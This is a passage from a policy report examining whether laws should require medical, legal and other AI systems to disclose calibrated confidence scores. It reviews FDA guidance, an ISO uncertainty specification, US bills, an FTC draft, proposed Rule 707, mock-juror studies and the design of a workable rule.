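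To make that review possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain the software's method in plain language, along with its data and validation results. It also recommends that the software alert the doctor to problems with the patient's data, such as missing or unexpected values. These alerts are the closest the guidance comes to per-case disclosure. A note that the child's white blood cell count is missing gives the doctor a reason for caution, but doesn't show whether the chance of appendicitis is now 85% or 50%.

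### What the FDA asks of AI devices

Software that counts as a device faces stricter requirements. For example, a binding regulation covers software that helps radiologists judge whether a suspicious lesion is cancer. The manufacturer must show that radiologists perform better with the software than without it, using suitable measures of diagnostic accuracy such as sensitivity (the share of cancers found). The labelling must summarize the tests and describe when the software may not perform as expected, such as on poor images or for certain groups of patients.

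Testing radiologists as they use the software is more informative about decisions than testing the software alone, because people can ignore an accurate score or follow an inaccurate one. But it does not replace a calibration check, since radiologists could improve because the software draws their attention to lesions they had overlooked, even if the probabilities it displays are much too high.

In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant groups of patients. These intervals are easily confused with confidence scores for individual patients. Suppose a system detects appendicitis in 180 of 200 children who have it, a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. The interval describes how precisely the test measured the system's average performance.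 Testing more children would narrow it, but the doctor would still not know which children's appendicitis the system is likely to miss.

The FDA allows devices to show a result for each patient that reflects uncertainty. In 2024 it authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, which places patients in one of four risk categories. These categories can be useful without a precise percentage, as long as the manufacturer reports what share of patients in each category develop sepsis. A hospital with sicker patients would have to check whether the same rates apply there.

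Generative AI is harder to test because it can produce an unlimited variety of answers. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on testing it against clinicians. The paper invites comments but imposes no duties. Comparing AI with clinicians gives regulators a familiar standard, but comparing accuracy alone would leave out confidence. Suppose doctors are right on 85 of 100 cases, and a model is right on 88 while stating 99% confidence in every answer. The model would be more accurate, but it would state its 12 wrong answers as confidently as its correct ones. The doctors might have asked for another scan in most of the 15 cases they got wrong. To detect this difference, a test would have to record both the doctors' and the model's confidence, and give credit for referring doubtful cases to someone else.

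### An international standard for uncertainty

A technical standard could supply the detail that these rules lack. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC TS 25223, which is meant to provide guidance and requirements for quantifying uncertainty in AI systems. Besides confidence scores, uncertainty quantification includes methods such as prediction ranges and the sets of possible answers that conformal prediction returns.

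The project is still in development. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO and IEC publish when a subject is still evolving or they cannot yet agree on a full international standard. Compliance would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it. A provider that followed the specification would not, by that alone, be presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements, because only European standards that the EU has formally recognized give that presumption. But a provider could use the specification to justify its choice of metrics under the Act, and a hospital could cite it in a purchase contract instead of writing its own definition of calibration.

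ISO 15189, a standard many medical laboratories follow to gain accreditation, already requires them to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements and to give doctors that information on request. A doctor can ask, for example, how far a child's white blood cell count might be from the true value. Estimating uncertainty is easier for a laboratory than for the provider of a diagnostic AI, because the laboratory can measure the same blood sample many times and see how much the results vary. Asking an AI the same question many times shows only how consistent it is, so its provider also needs to check its answers against cases with confirmed diagnoses.

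## Proposed disclosure requirements and the arguments over them

Lawmakers, judges, doctors and scholars have proposed several disclosure duties beyond current rules, but none of these proposals is known to require a calibrated confidence score for each output. Most would require developers to publish information about their systems, parties in court to show that AI evidence is reliable, or patients to be told that AI was involved in their care.

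### Two Senate bills and an FTC draft

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would offer AI developers protection from lawsuits in return for openness. According to VentureBeat (2025), a developer would be immune from civil suits over the use of its AI by professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, if it published:

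- a model card describing the training data, evaluation methods, performance metrics, intended uses and limitations
- the full system prompt and other instructions that shape the model's behaviour, with a written justification for any trade secrets it removed
- the model's known failure modes

The developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of changing the model or discovering a flaw. It would lose its immunity if it missed the deadline or acted recklessly. Doctors and lawyers would remain liable to their patients and clients.

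A lawyer might learn from the model card that a model answers 90% of bar exam questions correctly, but not how likely it is to be right about the contract in front of them. Disclosing the model's instructions could reveal more about overconfidence. If a commercial legal tool's instructions required a definitive verdict, as the prompt in the Indian contract law test did, customers could see that requirement.

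Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the bill, tentatively endorsed it but pointed out that a company could keep its instructions secret by accepting liability. He also worried that companies would remove too much from the documents and that 30 days could be too long in a crisis. The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

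The same deadline applies to a bill that two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford, announced in September 2026. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Such requirements usually produce reports about a system as a whole.

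The FTC has also drafted a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the FTC would consider a developer likely to deceive consumers if it steers a system away from the objectives that users set or reasonably expect. The FTC is mainly concerned with deliberate changes, including those that companies make to comply with state laws against discrimination. It says that misrepresenting how likely hallucinations are could be deceptive, but it does not consider hallucinations deceptive in themselves.

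Under the draft policy, the FTC could argue that a company misrepresents its tax app's error rate if the app displays "99% confidence" on answers that are right 80% of the time. A company that displays no score makes no such claim, so the policy could encourage companies to leave scores out. Public comments on the draft closed on July 31, 2026. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law.

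### AI evidence in court

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to base their opinions on sufficient facts and reliable methods. It is less clear what happens when a party presents an AI's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to the output itself.

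The first version covered all "machine-generated evidence". It drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), and most commenters thought the term was too broad. The draft's explanatory note listed a mercury thermometer as a simple scientific instrument, and the American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, noted how much a Google Maps result differs from a thermometer reading.

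In May 2026 the committee produced a narrower draft that covers only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the facts of the case. That would ordinarily require an expert, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

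The requirement about the facts of the case comes closest to per-case disclosure. Suppose a facial recognition program matches a suspect to a dark, blurred image with a score of 0.92. The prosecution would have to show that the program works on images like that one. It could do this well with a test showing how many matches with similar scores, on similar images, were right. But the program would not have to produce a score, and the rule would apply only to evidence at trial, so it would not help a lawyer who uses AI to decide which cases to cite.

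Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that it was more than three years away. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the judiciary's Standing Committee sent the rule back for further study in June. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are moving towards shelving the project.

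Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI, according to the abstract of his article reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). A witness generally cannot repeat what another person told them, but no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The advisory committee considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI. Bellin replies that the hearsay framework is well suited to deciding which AI statements a court should admit, though neither approach would require a calibration test.

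### Proposals for patients and doctors

Some proposals would require disclosing to patients only that AI was involved. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, starts from the American law of informed consent. Under *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a leading case, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important to a decision. Courts already treat the involvement of a different surgeon or a trainee as relevant. Rodriguez argues that AI involvement is relevant for the same reason, and proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule that would require doctors to acknowledge AI when it becomes a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision, but not to explain how it works or offer care without it.

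A hospital could comply with a rule to disclose AI use without testing anything, which makes the rule cheaper to follow than a duty to disclose confidence. But the argument that patients should be told what matters to their decisions could also justify requiring more disclosure. A patient deciding whether to have surgery would probably find "the AI is right in about 60% of cases like yours" more important than "an AI read your scan".

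The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, called in November 2026 for laws requiring AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data and to carry adequate liability insurance, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The AMA also wants laws protecting doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. If a hospital or insurer required the use of a product that then caused harm, the AMA would hold both that organisation and the vendor responsible.

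An independent commission that advises the United Kingdom's medicines regulator (the MHRA) published 44 recommendations in September 2026 (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The government accepted all of them in October (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026). They include staged authorisation for new models, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to a learner driver's L-plates. HTN also lists "transparency for device users" among the commission's themes. That could lead to a duty to show doctors how certain a system is, or only to clearer instructions.

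| Proposal | What it would reveal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | A model's test results, limits, failure modes and instructions | Not enacted |
| Senate disclosure bill | Information from certain AI companies | Announced in September 2026 |
| FTC policy statement | Hidden steering of outputs | Draft; comments closed in July 2026 |
| Rule 707 | Whether AI evidence is reliable | Sent back for study |
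| Algorithmic Disclosure Rule | That AI took part in a medical judgment | Academic proposal |
| AMA policy | A product's limits and performance data | The AMA is lobbying for laws |
| UK commission | More information for device users, in a form not yet settled | Government accepted the recommendations |

### Arguments for a mandate

Supporters of a mandate can point out that the law holds professionals responsible for relying on AI but doesn't give them the information to decide when to rely on it. The AMA describes a case in which an AI recommends a plausible treatment from incomplete laboratory results and the doctor may be unable to check what the AI received. pharmaphorum's *How good design turns conversational AI into reliable healthcare* argues that the way a system presents its uncertainty determines whether its outputs lead to safe action.

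One objection to requiring confidence scores is that they have improved people's decisions in some experiments but not in others. A score also doesn't necessarily fall when information is missing. The argument for requiring scores is stronger when answers are hard to check. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a few minutes, and has to do so whatever the score. A radiologist with hundreds of scans to read cannot study each one for an hour, and reliable scores would show which ones need more time.

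Vendors also have a commercial reason to make their systems sound sure. Suppose two diagnostic systems are each right in 80% of cases, but one displays 80% confidence and the other 95%. The second will look better in a sales demonstration, and a hospital might need months of records to discover that it is overconfident. If only one vendor publishes its calibration results, it may lose customers to rivals that publish nothing. Requiring all vendors to publish theirs would remove that disadvantage.

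Opponents can answer that hospitals already have contracts and consumer protection law, though both have the gaps described earlier. A mandate could also be badly designed. In the example of the two vendors, if the law required both to display a score but nobody tested the scores, the overconfident vendor would keep its advantage.

Supporters can also cite as a precedent ISO/IEC 17025, the main international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, which requires them to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. A testing laboratory must report that uncertainty if it matters to the validity or use of the result, if the customer asks for it, or if it affects whether the result complies with a limit.

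Suppose the legal limit for blood alcohol is 0.08%, and a forensic laboratory measures a driver's at 0.083%, with an uncertainty of 0.005 percentage points at about 95% confidence. The true value could plausibly be as low as 0.078%, which is below the limit. If the laboratory reports that a result is above or below a limit, the standard requires it to apply a documented decision rule that accounts for the uncertainty. For example, it might report a driver as over the limit only if the reading is at least 0.085%. A doctor does something similar when comparing a confidence score with a treatment threshold.

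The laboratory precedent shows that a whole industry can report uncertainty without a legal limit on how large that uncertainty may be. But laboratories have an easier task than AI providers, as with the blood tests described earlier. They also follow the standard voluntarily unless a law or customer requires it. The precedent therefore supports independent testing and clear decision rules more strongly than it supports putting a percentage on every AI output.

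### Arguments against a mandate

The most direct argument against a mandate is that current scores are too unreliable. Overconfidence is common, especially on hard tasks, and a precise-looking number could give a bad answer more authority. This is a good reason not to require a score from every system, but a weaker objection to a rule that lets a provider display a percentage only after the system passes a test on the relevant task. If a system failed the test but its scores still ranked cases well, it could use them to decide which cases a person should check first.

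A rule requiring AI systems to disclose confidence scores would suit some systems much better than others. A system that estimates the risk of appendicitis performs one task, and the hospital can usually find out whether the patient had the disease, so developers can test and correct the system's scores. A chatbot that writes legal advice makes many claims, some of which no court has settled, so a single percentage may have no clear meaning. A rule that treated both systems the same way would be either unworkable for the chatbot or too weak for the diagnostic system.

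People can misunderstand even an accurate confidence score. In interviews described earlier, one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer. Regulators could require providers to test their displays on the intended users and measure whether decisions improve. This would take longer than asking users which display they prefer, but users' preferences have been a poor guide to which displays help. If no display helped, regulators could still require providers to publish test results for buyers.

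Providers could also game any metric that the law named. The system that gives every answer a score of 0.69 shows that a low expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough. A provider could also add easy cases to the test. Suppose a system states 80% confidence on 500 difficult cases and is right on 65% of them, an error of 0.15. The provider adds 1,500 easy cases on which the system states 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time. The overall ECE falls to

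(500 / 2,000) × 0.15 + (1,500 / 2,000) × 0 = 0.0375

The system would now pass a limit of 0.05, although it is no better on the difficult cases. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the cases itself, keeping them secret, and reporting the results by difficulty. It would also need to measure whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, to catch systems that give every case the same score. These steps make gaming harder, but secret cases become less useful each time a provider learns something from its results.

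Some firms might respond by hedging everything. If the law punished only mistakes made with confidence above 90%, a provider could cap every score at 89%. The penalty therefore has to cover underconfidence too, as the Brier score and other proper scoring rules do. But scoring rules cannot stop firms from adding general warnings. Under the FTC draft, a disclaimer hidden in the terms of service would not be enough, but a prominent warning on every answer would be no more useful.

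Finally, testing could be a greater burden for small providers than for large ones, relative to their size. Suppose an audit needs 2,000 cases and a clinician takes ten minutes to confirm each outcome. That is about 333 hours of work, or less than two hours per hospital for a provider that serves 200 hospitals, but 67 hours per hospital for a provider that serves five. AdvaMed, the American device makers' association, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. According to a UK government report, the evidence that the UK commission collected also included warnings that over-regulation could slow access to useful technology.

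Exempting small companies would be a poor solution, because an overconfident score harms a patient just as much when a small company made the system. A public body could instead collect one set of cases and test every provider's system on it, so that providers shared the cost. Regulators could also limit the duty to high-risk uses. Staged authorisation would also help by letting a new provider start in a few hospitals and gather outcomes there before selling more widely.

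### What jurors think when a doctor disagrees with the AI

A confidence score could also affect who is liable when something goes wrong. There are few legal precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology, so Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented simulated cases to mock jurors. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes their study, published in *NEJM AI*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient had irreversible brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of the jurors sided against the radiologist. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided against the radiologist.

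In both cases, jurors sided against the radiologist more often than when the AI had also missed the problem. Many jurors would sympathize with a badly injured patient anyway, so the percentages don't measure the effect of the AI's warning alone. Real juries also hear from experts on both sides. But the direction of the result supports doctors' worry that an AI's disagreement will count against them.

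Jurors who saw data on the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against the radiologist. Suppose an AI checks 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a brain bleed. It flags 90 of the bleeds and 5% of the other 9,900 scans, which is 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, or about 15%, are right. A juror who hears only that the AI spotted the bleed may think the system is much more reliable than that.

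The mock jurors saw average error rates, which support system-level disclosure. The effect of a confidence score for the patient's own scan is harder to predict. A low score would help a radiologist who dismissed an alert only if the score was below the threshold for acting. If a second scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bleed is above 5%, a score of 15% would show that the radiologist should have ordered one. A low score could also hurt a doctor who followed the AI. A surgeon who performed a dangerous operation based on a diagnosis with 55% confidence would have to explain why they did not order another test first.

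Doctors can be sued even when they use calibrated scores correctly. Suppose a radiologist follows the same 5% threshold and dismisses 1,000 alerts with a calibrated score of 2%. About 20 of those patients will have a bleed, and each could show a jury that the AI had flagged it. The jury would not hear from the roughly 980 others, who avoided an unnecessary scan. The radiologist's lawyer could use calibration results to explain the decision, but a cautious radiologist might order all 1,000 scans to avoid being sued. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine. He and his colleagues have found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk, if they have the time.

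Providers could use low scores to protect themselves from liability. In a wrongful death case in Alabama over a heart screening tool, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A provider that had displayed "60% confidence" could similarly argue that it had warned the doctor. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that people consistently see doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, and this argument would add to that tendency.

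One fair way to divide responsibility would be by whether the score was calibrated. If diagnoses with a score of 95% are right 95% of the time, the doctor should be responsible for how they used the score. If the provider claimed 95% but such diagnoses are right only 70% of the time, the doctor relied on a false statement, and the provider should bear more of the liability. Neither the RISE Act nor the AMA's policy makes this distinction. The RISE Act would protect developers that publish the required documents, even if those documents left out calibration. The AMA's proposal would protect doctors who use a product as intended, which could weaken their incentive to question a doubtful output unless the intended use includes checking low scores.

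### What a workable rule would specify

A law that only required AI systems to "disclose uncertainty" would leave providers to decide what to measure and how to present it. The table shows how a more specific rule might apply to the appendicitis system.

| Element | Possible requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the chance of appendicitis from the first blood results and ultrasound | The score gets credit for information that arrives after the decision |
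| Population | Children with abdominal pain in general emergency departments, with separate results for toddlers | An average hides errors in one group |
| Metric | Scores close to observed rates around the treatment threshold, plus a minimum AUROC | The provider reports whichever figure looks best |
| Tester | An independent body, using cases the provider has not seen | The provider picks easy cases |
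| Display | A percentage with a plain explanation, and no percentage for untested groups | Doctors misread the score |
| Log | Score, model version, decision and outcome, including a sample of children sent home | Calibration changes and nobody notices |
| Penalty | Correct or remove a failing score within 30 days, with fines for hiding results | The provider hedges, or stops looking for errors |

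The metric should focus on scores near the treatment threshold, where errors are most likely to change decisions. For a threshold of 10%, the tester needs about 385 children with scores near 10% to estimate the true rate to within 3 percentage points.

The rule also has to allow for chance. Suppose a system fails if the observed rate in any of five score bands is more than 3 percentage points from that band's average score. If each band has just enough cases for a 95% margin of error of 3 points, a perfectly calibrated system would fail at least one band about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The regulator could require more cases, or fail a system only when the evidence shows that the true gap exceeds the limit. As in the laboratory standard, it should publish its decision rule in advance.

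Each hospital would still need to check the scores on its own patients. A small hospital may see too few cases to detect an error, so several hospitals might have to pool their logs. The rule would also need to require providers to share scores and hospitals to share outcomes.

Harsh fines for miscalibration would discourage providers from looking for it. A provider that finds and reports a problem could instead avoid a fine by correcting the score or removing it from the screen. Providers that conceal results or keep displaying a score they know is wrong would be fined. A provider that removes the score should still have to publish its test results. Otherwise, it could escape the rule by displaying a diagnosis such as "appendicitis" without a score.

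A general chatbot has no fixed task or population, so no regulator could test its confidence on everything a user might ask. The rule could instead cover the uses a provider advertises, such as checking legal citations or diagnosing abdominal pain. A doctor who asked a general chatbot about the child would still get an answer without a tested confidence score.
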